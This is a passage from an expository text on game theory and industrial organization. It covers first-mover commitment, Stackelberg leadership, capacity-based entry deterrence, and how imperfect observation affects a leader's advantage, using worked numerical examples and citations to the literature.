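The outcome when one firm commits before the other responds is called the Stackelberg outcome. It is one of the simultaneous game's equilibria when F is above 9, and a new outcome when F is below 9. The leader's output jumps from 6 to about 10.2 as F rises past 0.77. It then falls back to 6 as F rises to 9, because higher fixed costs make the follower easier to keep out.

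If the fixed cost F is 4, the leader can deter entry by producing 12 − 2√4 = 8. If the follower entered, its best output would be 2 at a margin of 2, so it would earn 4 before paying F. It would make no profit, so it stays out. The leader then sells 8 units at a margin of 4 and earns 32, or 28 after paying F, compared with 14 if it accommodated entry and 12 in the Cournot outcome. Total output is 8, as in the Cournot outcome, so consumers pay the same price, but only one firm pays the fixed cost.

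When the leader produces 8, the follower is indifferent about entering, but there is still only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the follower stays out. If the follower would enter at 8, the leader would want to produce very slightly more than 8. There is no smallest number above 8, so the leader would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium. If the leader could only choose outputs in steps of 0.1, there would also be an equilibrium in which the follower would enter at 8 and the leader therefore produces 8.1.

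An output of 8 with the rival out of the market is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because a firm that expects no competition prefers to produce 6. In the sequential game, the leader could also raise its profit before F from 32 to 36 by cutting output to 6 once the follower has stayed out. A follower that expected this cut would enter, because it could earn 9 − 4 = 5 against an output of 6. Deterrence therefore requires the leader's commitment to produce 8 to remain binding after the follower stays out.

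Once Airbus has stayed out, producing is still Boeing's best choice. Boeing needs the commitment only in case Airbus enters, because Boeing would otherwise prefer to withdraw.

The effect of a first move also depends on what it commits the leader to. At F = 12, if the leader could commit to being in the market but not to producing 6, the follower would enter, because the leader would then cut its output.

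### When leading helps and when it hurts

A leader can commit to the action it would take in a pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the follower has a single best reply to that action, the leader gets at least its payoff in that equilibrium. A firm in one of the entry games above therefore does at least as well by leading as in its best pure equilibrium.

Some games have no pure equilibrium, and in these a visible commitment to a single action can hurt the player who makes it. The standard example is matching pennies, and an entry game can have the same structure. An entrant can open a shop in one of two towns, and the incumbent can afford a price war in only one. The entrant gains 1 if the incumbent defends the wrong town and loses 1 if it defends the right one, and the incumbent's payoffs are the reverse. If they choose simultaneously, each picks a town at random and the entrant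 expects 0. If the entrant commits to a town and the incumbent sees this, the incumbent defends that town and the entrant loses 1. Both towns are equally bad for the entrant, so backward induction does not determine which one it picks.

The entrant can avoid this loss if it can commit to tossing a coin and the incumbent cannot see how the coin lands. It then expects 0, as in the simultaneous game. This is a commitment to a mixed strategy, because the follower learns the probabilities but not the resulting action. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir proved that leading in this way is never a disadvantage in a two-player game, in the sense that the interval of possible equilibrium payoffs for the leader is at least as good for it as the set of payoffs it could get in Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The interval shrinks to a single number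 in games without special coincidences among the payoffs. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they extended the analysis to a broader class of two-player games.

Conitzer's argument starts from the Nash equilibrium that the leader likes best. If the leader commits to its own strategy from that equilibrium, every action the follower uses in it is still a best reply. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as before. If not, the leader can often adjust its probabilities slightly to make the reply it wants strictly better for the follower.

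The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. The best correlated equilibrium for one player maximises its payoff subject to both players being willing to obey. If that player can commit, its own willingness to obey is no longer a constraint, and removing a constraint cannot lower the maximum.

Sometimes a mixed commitment is better than any pure one. Conitzer uses this game, with the leader choosing the row:

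| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, the leader plays Up because it is better whichever column the follower chooses. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, the follower still prefers Right and the leader's expected payoff is 2.49. At equal probabilities the follower is indifferent, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.5 if the follower chooses Right.

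Von Stengel and Zamir show that the guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, including those with several followers. The guarantee also requires the leader to commit fully. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose from within it later. If the available sets divide all possible actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the leader may get less than its lowest Cournot payoff.

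### Equilibria that survive a change of leader

If moving first is valuable, a player in an equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game may want to move before the other. In *A note on robustness of equilibria with respect to commitment opportunities*, Rosenthal (1991) called an equilibrium of a two-player game commitment robust if neither player could do better by moving first and showing its choice to the other.

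Neither pure equilibrium of the aircraft game passes this test. If Boeing is the sole producer, Airbus gets 0 but would get 100 by moving first, and the same is true of Boeing if Airbus is the sole producer. The mixed equilibrium fails too, because both firms expect 0. The Cournot outcome at F = 4 fails because each firm earns 12 after its fixed cost but could earn 28 as the leader. But with Krugman's subsidy of 10, production by Airbus alone is commitment robust. Boeing cannot gain by moving first because Airbus will produce anyway, and Airbus cannot gain because it already earns the most it can.

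van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, point out that many games have no commitment-robust equilibrium. They also question whether an equilibrium that fails the test is really in danger. Rosenthal compares the simultaneous game with two games in which someone has already decided who leads. If either player could move early, a player might hold back for fear that the other would commit at the same moment.

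They illustrate this with a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose another, and 0 if their choices differ. Only the outcome worth 2 is commitment robust. But if each player expects the other to commit immediately to the action worth 1, each does best by doing the same. Van Damme and Hurkens had to use quite restrictive definitions of equilibrium to rule out this worse outcome.

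### A refinement or a different game?

A refinement is a rule that discards some of a game's equilibria. Subgame perfection is a refinement because it reduces the three pure Nash equilibria of the sequential aircraft game to one. It is less clear whether letting Boeing move first also refines the simultaneous game or replaces it with a different game.

Conitzer believes that most game theorists would call the game with commitment a different game, since the order of moves and the players' information have changed. He finds this reasonable when the leader commits to a pure action. The quantity game supports this view. At F = 4, the leader produces 8 and the entrant stays out, which is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A refinement could not produce this outcome, because it can only remove equilibria.

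He argues that mixed commitments are also worth studying as a way of solving the original matrix. A leader can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so the tree for a mixed commitment has infinitely many branches. Working from the matrix avoids this and makes the calculation efficient. For each action of the follower, one finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make the action a best reply, and then picks the result that is best for the leader. Each search is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. In 2016 nobody had a comparably fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix.

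In some games, commitment does refine the simultaneous equilibria. In a security game, a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses one target to attack. Conitzer cites a result that every optimal mixed commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy when the two move simultaneously, under a mild assumption about which sets of targets a guard can cover. This result is awkward to express if the two versions are entirely separate games. He points out that correlated equilibrium could also be treated as Nash equilibrium in a game with an added mediator, but game theorists usually define it separately. He concludes that both views are useful, and concedes that the tree may make it easier to justify the leader's choice in terms of what the players know.

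Experiments suggest that the order of moves can matter, not only what players know about earlier moves. David Kreps reported in 1990 that when his Stanford students played a coordination game in which one player chose first but the other could not see the choice, the first mover's preferred equilibrium seemed to prevail over 70% of the time. Such a game is still simultaneous by definition, so the order should make no difference.

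Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2018), in *Rationalizability and Observability*, offer an explanation. Suppose Boeing decides first in secret, and both firms know it is secret. Airbus might still think that Boeing expects its decision to leak and is sure that Airbus expects this too. Airbus would then expect Boeing to produce, and would stay out. If Boeing thinks Airbus reasons this way, it produces, even though it knows there will be no leak. The same argument works if the doubt appears only at a much higher level of beliefs about beliefs. Penta and Zuazo-Garin show that in games like this one, such doubts typically select the equilibrium the earlier mover prefers. They don't claim that people reason through so many levels. But if their account is right, timing can select an equilibrium of the simultaneous game without turning it into a sequential one.

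### Conditions for a single outcome

For a visible first move to leave only one outcome by backward induction, several conditions must hold:

- One firm leads, and both firms know which one it is. If Boeing and Airbus commit at the same moment, they are playing the simultaneous game.
- The leader's move binds it. If Boeing could withdraw without cost after Airbus entered, Airbus would enter.
- The follower sees the move before it chooses, and the leader knows that it will.
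- The leader knows enough about the follower's payoffs to predict its reply.
- The follower has one best reply to each move the leader might make, or breaks ties in a way that the leader can predict. If there are several followers, their responses to each other must also leave only one outcome.
- One of the leader's moves is better for it than all the others, given these replies.
- The leader ignores threats that the follower would not want to carry out.

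## What makes the incumbent's first move binding

Boeing's first move settles the aircraft game only if Boeing would stay in the market after Airbus entered. The simplest way for a firm to ensure this is to spend money it cannot get back by leaving, which economists call a sunk cost.

Suppose F is 20 in the quantity game, where the margin per unit is 12 minus total output. If neither firm has paid F, either could be the monopolist. Now suppose the incumbent has already paid and cannot recover any of the money. From then on it earns 36 if it is alone, 16 against a rival and 0 if it leaves, so staying is better whatever the rival does. The entrant still has to pay F and would lose 4 by sharing the market, so it stays out, even if the two firms now decide simultaneously. The entrant has to know that the incumbent has paid, but it doesn't have to see the incumbent decide to stay.

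Only part of the cost has to be sunk. If the incumbent could sell its plant for 17, it would rather sell than earn 16 by sharing the market, and a monopoly for the entrant would be an equilibrium again. When F is 20, at least 4 of it must be unrecoverable.

An entrant can use sunk costs in the same way. In *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?*, Cabral and Ross (2007) study an incumbent that can respond to entry by raising its output until the entrant prefers to leave and recover the part of its entry cost that is not sunk. Suppose F is 4 and the incumbent chooses its output first after entry.

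- If the entrant could recover 2 by leaving, the incumbent would produce about 9.2 and drive it out, earning 25.9 instead of the 18 it would get by accommodating. The entrant would lose 2, so it never enters.
- If the entrant could recover only 0.5, the incumbent would have to produce about 10.6 to drive it out and would earn only 15. It accommodates instead, and the entrant makes a profit of 5.

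A small increase in the sunk share of entry costs usually hurts the entrant, but a large enough one makes it pointless for the incumbent to fight. Cabral and Ross mention Archer Daniels Midland, which decided in 1989 to enter the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, and built a plant three times the size of the next largest in the world. It used the spare capacity to persuade its rivals to join a price-fixing agreement, which the US Department of Justice later prosecuted. Airlines can recover most of their entry costs, and their attempts to enter markets have often failed, at least partly because incumbents responded aggressively.

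An incumbent's commitment to the market does not always deter entry. At F = 12, the entrant would still come in unless the incumbent could also commit to a high output.

### From low prices to capacity

Early theories of entry deterrence assumed this commitment. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 1994) recounts Joe Bain's 1956 argument that potential entrants act as if established firms would keep their output unchanged after entry. Economists call this assumption the Sylos postulate, after Paolo Sylos-Labini. It implies that an incumbent can deter entry by producing more than a monopolist would, which lowers the price to a "limit price". At F = 4, the incumbent would produce 8, like the leader in the quantity game.

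If the incumbent could freely adjust its output after entry, it would not want to keep producing 8. Both firms would produce 4, and the entrant would earn 12 after its fixed cost. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002) point out in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* that if demand and costs after entry do not depend on the earlier price, the entrant's expected profit shouldn't either. A low price can deter a rational entrant only if something links that price to what happens after entry.

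Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, made capacity, rather than price, the incumbent's commitment. A factory is hard to reverse, so it is a more plausible commitment than a price. In his model, entrants stay out because the incumbent has enough capacity to make entry unprofitable if it uses all of it, which Spence assumed it would. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (published in a journal in 1980), dropped this assumption. He had the firms play an ordinary quantity game after entry, so capacity could deter an entrant only if the incumbent would then find it profitable to use.

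### How much output capacity can commit a firm to

To illustrate Dixit's argument, suppose the price is 18 minus total output, each unit of capacity costs 6, and there are no running costs. A firm that builds only the capacity it uses has a margin of 12 minus total output, as before. But the incumbent builds and pays for its capacity before the entrant decides. When the entrant arrives, the incumbent can therefore produce up to that capacity at no further cost, and can expand beyond it at 6 per unit.

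If the entrant produces x, the incumbent's best output is (18 − x)/2 when additional units are free and (12 − x)/2 when they cost 6. If its capacity lies between these two numbers, it produces exactly at capacity. Producing less would reduce revenue without saving any cost, and the revenue from additional units would not cover the cost of expanding. The entrant must pay for all its capacity, so its best reply to an output of q is (12 − q)/2.

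The outcome after entry depends on the incumbent's capacity:

- With less than 4, the incumbent expands to 4, and the entrant also produces 4.
- With between 4 and 8, it produces at capacity and the entrant makes its best reply.
- With more than 8, it produces only 8 and leaves the rest idle. The entrant produces 2, and (18 − 2)/2 = 8.

The incumbent can therefore use capacity to commit to any output from 4 to 8, but no more. An entrant facing an output of 8 earns 4 before paying its fixed cost F, so the incumbent can keep it out only if F is at least 4.

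| Fixed cost F | Incumbent's capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 6 | Entry accommodated; the entrant produces 3 |
| 4 to 9 | 12 − 2√F | Entry deterred |
| 9 to 36 | 6 | Entry blockaded |

At F = 6.25, for example, the incumbent builds 7. An entrant's best output would then be 2.5, at a margin of 2.5, which would just cover F. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would still choose to produce 7, because its best output would be 7.75 if additional units were free and 4.75 if it had to pay for them. At F = 12, an ordinary monopolist's capacity of 6 deters an entrant that would have entered against an incumbent committed only to being in the market.

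Capacity also removes the incumbent's incentive, at F = 4, to cut output from 8 to 6 once the entrant has stayed out. The incumbent has already paid for all 8 units, so cutting back would save nothing. Revenue rises with output up to 9 units, so the incumbent produces all 8.

At F = 1, though, the incumbent would have to produce 10 to deter entry. A firm that could bind its output directly would do this, because it would earn 20 before its own fixed cost, compared with 18 from accommodating. Building 10 units of capacity wouldn't deter entry, because the entrant knows that the incumbent would use only 8 of them. The entrant would enter and earn 4 − 1 = 3. The incumbent would sell 8 units at a price of 8, for revenue of 64, after spending 60 on capacity, so it does better to build 6 and accommodate.

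Even then, it builds more than the 4 it would choose if it could not influence the entrant. If the entrant's output stayed the same, a small increase in capacity beyond 6 would add 3 more per unit to the incumbent's costs than to its revenue. But the entrant would cut its output by half a unit for each unit added, which would raise the price on the incumbent's 6 units and earn it an extra 3. Bagwell and Wolinsky show more generally that when an investment changes what a rival does later, a firm invests a different amount than it would if the rival's behavior were fixed.

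How much a firm can commit to depends on how much of its cost is sunk. Suppose capacity costs only 3 per unit and running costs are also 3, so the total is still 6. The incumbent then saves 3 for every unit it doesn't produce, and the most it can credibly promise to produce is 6 units instead of 8. It can now deter only entrants that an ordinary monopolist's capacity would already keep out.

### Whether idle capacity can deter entry

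Spence concluded that incumbents might hold capacity they do not normally use. In the example at F = 1, if the entrant believed the incumbent's threat to use all 10 units, the incumbent would build 10 and sell only 9, at a price of 9. It would earn 21 before its fixed cost, more than the 20 it would get by selling all 10. This matches Spence's finding that prices are higher and output lower than in limit-price models.

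In Dixit's model, the incumbent never holds idle capacity. Entry lowers the price the incumbent can get for any given output, which normally leads it to produce less. Capacity that was idle before entry would therefore stay idle afterwards, so building it would waste money.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Holding idle capacity to deter entry*, found an exception where demand is so curved that the incumbent wants to produce more after entry. Suppose the price is 54 divided by the square root of total output, and running costs are 9.8 per unit. Alone in the market, an incumbent with ample capacity would produce about 7.6 units. If an entrant sold one unit, the incumbent would produce about 8.3. The price would be lower, but it would fall less steeply as output rose, so the incumbent would lose less on its existing sales by expanding. It could therefore credibly hold about 0.7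 units of capacity in reserve. As Allen and colleagues note, this cannot happen if the demand curve is a straight line or bows outwards.

Allen and colleagues also cite Daniel Spulber's 1981 result that idle capacity can deter entry if the incumbent still chooses its output first after the entrant arrives. In the example at F = 1, an incumbent with 10 units of capacity would then use all 10 after entry, because the entrant would respond to a larger output by cutting its own. The entrant would make no profit, so it would stay out and the incumbent would sell only 9. Spence's outcome is therefore credible if the incumbent remains the first mover for long enough.

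### How much profit capacity can protect

Richard Schmalensee showed in 1981 that the limit on credible capacity also limits the profit an incumbent can protect. He assumed that the obstacle to entry is a minimum plant size. Suppose the price falls by 1 for each additional unit sold and an entrant must build at least m units of capacity.

To deter entry, the incumbent must build enough capacity that the price would fall to the full cost of a unit if both firms used all their capacity. If the smallest plant an entrant could build makes m units, its output would lower the price by m, so the incumbent's margin without entry is at most m. With capacity k, the incumbent earns at most k × m. But its threat to use all k units after entry must be credible. Selling the last unit would bring in the price but lower revenue from the other units by about k. The price would exceed the running cost of a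 unit by only the cost of a unit of capacity, so selling the last unit is profitable only if k is no larger than that capacity cost. The incumbent's profit therefore cannot exceed the cost of m units of capacity, which is the cost of the entrant's smallest plant.

If such a plant is cheap compared with the size of the market, the incumbent can't protect much profit. A fixed cost unrelated to plant size can protect more. At F = 4 in the earlier example, the incumbent earns 28 after its fixed cost, while an entrant would have to spend only 16 in total, 4 on F and 12 on two units of capacity.

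Uncertainty about demand makes deterrence harder still. *Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin 1999) models firms that build capacity before they know how strong demand will be. If demand is low, an incumbent with a lot of capacity won't want to use all of it, so the price falls less than it would if the incumbent produced at full capacity. If demand is high, the incumbent is already at capacity, so the price rises by the full amount. The entrant's average profit is therefore higher than under certainty, and the incumbent has to build more capacity to keep it out.

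In Maskin's example, the price is 3 minus total output, and capacity and running costs are each 1 per unit. Suppose the minimum plant is 0.2. With certain demand, the incumbent deters entry with a capacity of 0.8 and earns 0.16, compared with 0.125 if it accommodates. Now suppose the 3 is equally likely to be 3⅔ or 2⅓. Deterrence then requires a capacity of about 1.03, and the incumbent's expected profit falls to about 0.03. The incumbent therefore lets the entrant in, which still earns it 0.125 because it would build only 0.5 and use all of it even when demand was low.

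Maskin proves that a small amount of uncertainty can only move the incumbent from deterrence towards accommodation. Both firms in his model face the same uncertainty, but it hurts only the incumbent, because a firm with more output loses more revenue when it sells an additional unit and so finds it harder to promise full production.

### Price competition after entry

In Dixit's main model, firms choose quantities after entry, but many firms set prices. If the products are identical and firms can expand instantly, price competition drives the price down to cost. An entrant could not then recover its fixed cost, so the incumbent would not need extra capacity to deter entry.

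Allen and colleagues argue that this conclusion depends on the unrealistic assumption that firms can expand instantly. In their model, the incumbent builds capacity, the entrant sees this and builds its own, and then both set prices without being able to add more. Depending on costs, the incumbent may deter entry with capacity that it uses fully or leaves partly idle. Idle capacity can deter entry because the firms may randomise their prices after entry. The incumbent sells less when the entrant undercuts it, but when its own price is lower, it uses its spare capacity to sell more, which reduces the entrant's expected profit. Idle capacity is more likely when capacity is cheap and when the incumbent has lower production costs than the entrant.

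They also correct Dixit's analysis of price competition between firms with different products. Dixit thought building first would give the incumbent some of the advantages of a leader. If fixed costs are so low that entry is certain, the incumbent would like to commit to a small capacity, because it would then have less reason to cut its price and the entrant would charge more in response. But if the incumbent can expand after entry, building a small factory doesn't commit it to staying small. It can commit only to being more aggressive, which would lower both firms' prices, so it gains nothing from building first.

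An incumbent trying to keep the entrant out wants the entrant's profit to be as low as possible. Large capacity can help reduce that profit whether firms compete in prices or quantities. The form of competition matters more once the incumbent has decided to accommodate entry. Bagwell and Wolinsky describe a similar reversal in trade policy, where governments want to subsidise their exporters in a model with quantity competition and tax them in a model with price competition.

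### When the incumbent would rather withdraw

A firm may also try to deter entry by filling the market with its own products. Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, showed that the incumbent might want to withdraw some of these products after entry, even though their development costs are sunk, because competition over one product can reduce the incumbent's profit on another.

Suppose an incumbent sells both tea and coffee, production is costless, and sales of each drink are 12 minus its own price plus half the price of the other. A rival then starts selling identical coffee. With two sellers, the price of coffee falls to zero. The incumbent earns nothing from coffee, and because coffee is cheap, it can earn at most 36 from tea, by charging 6. If it stops selling coffee, the rival raises its price, both drinks sell for 8, and each firm earns 64. The incumbent therefore withdraws its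 coffee unless doing so would cost more than 28. The rival can foresee this, so it enters if its entry cost is below 64.

The incumbent's sunk cost makes staying in the coffee market free, but the incumbent would still gain by leaving, so the sunk cost doesn't commit it to staying. Judd finds that monopoly is less likely to survive when the products are close substitutes, when exit is cheap and when firms selling the same product compete fiercely.

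His result partly depends on there being only two places in the market to fill. In *Credible Spatial Preemption Revisited in Entry-Exit Game*, Murooka (2010) considers customers who are spread evenly around a circle and pay to travel to a shop. An incumbent with five evenly spaced shops would close some of them after entry, but it would keep at least two to hold on to its market share, which can be enough to make entry unprofitable. But Murooka proves this only for entry costs between about 22% and 25% of the cost of travelling once round the circle, and only if the incumbent can recover little of its investment by closing a shop.

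An incumbent with only one product may also leave if it has large fixed costs that it can avoid by shutting down. Wickelgren (2000), in *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence Strategies*, gives the example of American Airlines, which decided to abandon its hub in San Jose shortly after Southwest Airlines began flying there.

In Wickelgren's model, making entry more expensive does not reduce the probability of entry if only the entrant knows how strong a competitor it is and the incumbent might leave after entry. Higher entry costs would discourage weaker entrants, so the incumbent would expect any firm that did enter to be strong and would be more likely to leave. The chance of a monopoly would then attract entrants again, until the two effects cancelled out. The incumbent can deter entry only by raising the profit it would earn alongside a rival, which makes its threat to stay more credible.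 Advertising that increases demand for both firms' products can therefore deter entry, though it would encourage entry if the incumbent were certain to stay.

### When the entrant's capacity drives the incumbent out

Avoidable fixed costs can reverse Dixit's result. Bagwell and Ramey (1996), in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, add these costs to his model and find that several equilibria may exist after entry, including one in which the firms share the market and another in which the entrant has it to itself. They select between these by forward induction, that is, by inferring a player's intentions from its earlier choices.

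Return to the example where the price is 18 minus total output and capacity costs 6 per unit. Suppose that each firm must also pay 30 to operate, but can avoid this by shutting down. The incumbent has built 6 units of capacity. If an entrant builds 8, there are two equilibria in the game that follows:

- Both firms produce 6. Each has revenue of 36, which covers the operating cost of 30.
- The entrant produces 8 and the incumbent shuts down. If the incumbent stayed, its revenue would be at most 25.

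Backward induction alone does not determine which of these occurs. The entrant has already spent 48 on capacity and must pay another 30 to operate. Counting both costs, it would lose 42 if the firms shared the market and make 2 if it were alone. It could have earned 0 by staying out, so it presumably built the plant because it expects the incumbent to leave.

The incumbent can reach this conclusion from the fairly weak assumption that the entrant does not follow a plan that is certain to lose money. Even if it were alone, the entrant would have to produce at least 7.3 to recover its total cost of 78. The incumbent therefore expects the entrant to produce at least that much. The incumbent's revenue would then be below 29, so it shuts down.

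In this example, the firm that built second gets the market, and the incumbent could not have prevented this by building more. When avoidable costs are lower, the incumbent can respond by building less, so that the entrant can profit without driving the incumbent out. Bagwell and Ramey (1990) called this "judo tactics" in an earlier version of the paper. As avoidable costs rise, the incumbent has to settle for a smaller share than the entrant and eventually give up the market.

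It is doubtful that people reason this way. In *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle*, Cabrales and Brandts report a laboratory test of a game inspired by Bagwell and Ramey's model. The incumbent tended to keep the market. Players seemed to think that the first mover had an advantage even if it had not committed to any capacity, and experience with the game did not change this. Forward induction requires the incumbent to treat the entrant's investment as a sign of what the entrant intends, but the entrant could equally have made a mistake or expected the incumbent to back down for some other reason.

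### Commitments that leave the leader some choice

Most real commitments rule out some actions and leave others open. Bizzotto and colleagues give the example of a fishing company whose rivals can see how many boats it sends out. The company has committed not to catch more than the boats can carry, but it can still catch less.

An upper limit of this kind would not help a firm in the original quantity game. Suppose entry has already happened, so fixed costs no longer matter. If the leader caps its output above 4, both firms still produce 4 and the leader earns 16. If it caps its output below 4, it earns less. Dixit's incumbent gains because it has paid for its capacity in advance, which makes high output cheap.

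A minimum output can help the leader. Suppose the leader can install equipment that commits it to producing at least 7. It produces exactly 7, because it would prefer to produce less once the follower has responded. The follower produces 2.5, and the leader earns 17.5, almost as much as the 18 it would earn if it could commit to any output. If the minimum were 9, the leader would earn only 13.5 and would do better without the equipment.

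If the available commitments divide all possible outputs into separate intervals, the leader can choose the interval that contains its Cournot output, so it cannot do worse than in the Cournot outcome. Bizzotto and colleagues show that the leader can do worse when a commitment has a gap in the middle. In their example, unit costs fall as output rises, and the leader's Cournot output is 5/11. The leader can use old equipment to produce up to 1/8, install new equipment to produce between 1/8 and 1/3, or outsource to produce more than 1/3, but only installing the new equipment is a commitment.

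If the leader doesn't install the new equipment, the follower may expect it to use the old equipment and therefore produce a lot. The leader would then do best to produce only 1/8, because any output above 1/3 would be too much. To avoid this equilibrium, the leader may install the new equipment and produce 1/3. It then earns about a third less than in the Cournot outcome, so it would be better off if it could make no commitments at all.

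### Contracts, product design and antibiotics

A firm can also bind itself and its customers by contract. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* work through a model that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1987. A buyer values a product at 1, and the incumbent can make it for 0.5. An entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the entrant enters if its cost is below 0.5. The incumbent can offer a contract with a price of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5 if the buyer goes elsewhere. An entrant would have to charge 0.25 or less to win the customer, so the probability of entry falls from one half to one quarter. The buyer is no worse off on average and is willing to sign. The incumbent gains at the expense of entrants, some of which could have made the product more cheaply.

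Product design can serve the same purpose as capacity. *Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies firms that sell statistical prediction models. A model's average squared error is the sum of squared bias, which is systematic, variance, which comes from the particular training data, and noise that no model can remove. A customer can buy two models and average their predictions, which reduces variance but does not remove a bias that both models share.

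If both firms sell models with the same bias and variance, averaging halves the variance, so the entrant can charge half the variance for its model. Suppose entry costs 1.2 and the incumbent's most accurate model has a variance of 3. An entrant with the same design could charge 1.5 and would enter. If the incumbent switches to a design with a variance of 2 and a squared bias 1.2 higher, its total error rises by only 0.2. An entrant using that design could charge only 1, so it would stay out. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that an incumbent may choose additional bias for this reason even when the entrant can choose a different design. They assume that the incumbent cannot change its model after the entrant decides. If the incumbent could cheaply retrain, it would want to return to the more accurate model once the entrant had stayed out, so its original choice would not be a commitment.

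Sometimes an incumbent deters entry by producing less. In *Entry deterrence and antibiotic conservation under post-entry Bertrand competition* (Mazzoleni and Virk, 2025), a firm sells an antibiotic for one period before a rival can introduce another. The more the firm sells, the more resistant bacteria become to its drug. Resistance also affects the rival's drug, but less strongly, so heavy sales make the rival's drug better by comparison. If the rival enters, the firms compete on price and the firm with the better drug takes the whole market.

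With the values Mazzoleni and Virk use to illustrate the model, a monopolist with no threat of entry would sell 1.33 units in the first period. If the rival's entry cost is 4.5, the incumbent deters it by selling 1 unit instead. It then earns 10.5 over the two periods, compared with 10.7 if there were no threat and 8 if it let the rival in. Its first-period output is a commitment because it cannot later undo the resistance its sales caused or create the resistance it avoided before the rival decided. In an earlier version of the model, with quantity competition after entry, the incumbent might conserve its drug or deplete it, depending on the rival's development costs and how far resistance to one drug carries over to the other.

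## When the rival sees the first move imperfectly

An incumbent's commitment can deter an entrant only if the entrant knows about it. Boeing's head start and Dixit's factory both work because the second firm sees exactly what the first has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small chance of error in what the second firm sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

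In Bagwell's model, the leader chooses an action and the follower receives a signal of it. The signal is usually right, but any signal can follow any action. Expectations are correct in equilibrium, so if the leader's equilibrium strategy is to take one action for certain, the follower knows that action before the signal arrives. If the signal contradicts this, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong. It therefore gives the same reply to every signal, provided it has only one best reply to the action it expects.

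Because the leader knows its choice will not affect the follower's reply, it picks the best action against that reply. Each firm is then choosing its best response to a fixed action by the other, as in a simultaneous game. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly those of the simultaneous game, even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million.

### Boeing, Airbus and an unreliable report

Suppose Boeing decides first and Airbus receives a report of the decision that is wrong 1% of the time. Both equilibria of the simultaneous game then return. If Airbus expects Boeing to produce, it dismisses any report that Boeing has stayed out, and stays out itself, so Boeing produces and earns 100. If Airbus expects Boeing to stay out, it dismisses any report that Boeing is producing, and produces. Boeing would lose 5 by producing too, so it stays out.

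When Airbus could see Boeing's decision, the second equilibrium relied on an empty threat. When Airbus has only an unreliable report, the equilibrium needs no threat, because Airbus produces in the belief that the report is false. Subgame perfection cannot rule this out, because Airbus never knows for certain which node it is at, so no subgame begins with its decision. Boeing's preferred outcome is still an equilibrium, but the second equilibrium now survives as well.

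There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Boeing produces about 17% of the time and expects to earn 0. Airbus always produces after a report that Boeing is out, and 95% of the time after a report that Boeing is in. As the error rate shrinks, Boeing produces less often, so this equilibrium approaches the one in which only Airbus produces.

### Quantity games with a single equilibrium

Noise hurts the leader more in the quantity game without a fixed cost, which has only one equilibrium when the firms move simultaneously. If the follower sees the leader's output exactly, the leader produces 6, the follower produces 3, and the leader earns 18. If the follower has only a noisy signal but expects 6, it produces 3 whatever the signal. The leader could then raise its profit to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, so the follower's expectation of 6 would be wrong. The only output the leader would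 not want to change is 4, which gives the Cournot outcome and a profit of 16.

Boeing's preferred outcome remains an equilibrium because Boeing still wants to produce when Airbus stays out. The quantity leader, by contrast, would produce less if the follower did not respond to its actual output.

Entry deterrence can escape this result because it can leave the follower indifferent between entering and staying out. If the fixed cost F is 4, an entrant facing an output of 8 earns 0 either way, so it loses nothing by basing its decision on the signal. Suppose the signal's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the entrant comes in only if the signal is below about 7.76. The leader's best output is then exactly 8. Entry occurs less than 1% of the time, and the leader keeps almost all of its profit of 28. But the Cournot outcome is also an equilibrium, and the entrant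 gains nothing by acting on a signal when it is already sure of the leader's output.

### Mixed equilibria that preserve the leader's advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

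The payoffs from an experiment in Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrate this. S is each player's Stackelberg action and C is each player's Cournot action. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

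The follower wants to match the leader. The leader earns 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so both play C in the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the follower could see the leader's move before choosing, the leader would play S, the follower would match it, and the leader would earn 4.80 instead of 3.20.

The signal is wrong with probability ε. The leader randomises only if choosing S makes the follower more likely to play S, by exactly enough to offset the 1.60. Each extra percentage point adds 0.032 to the leader's payoff, so the follower must be 50 percentage points more likely to play S when the leader chooses S than when it chooses C. After a signal, the follower randomises only if it thinks the leader is equally likely to have played S or C.

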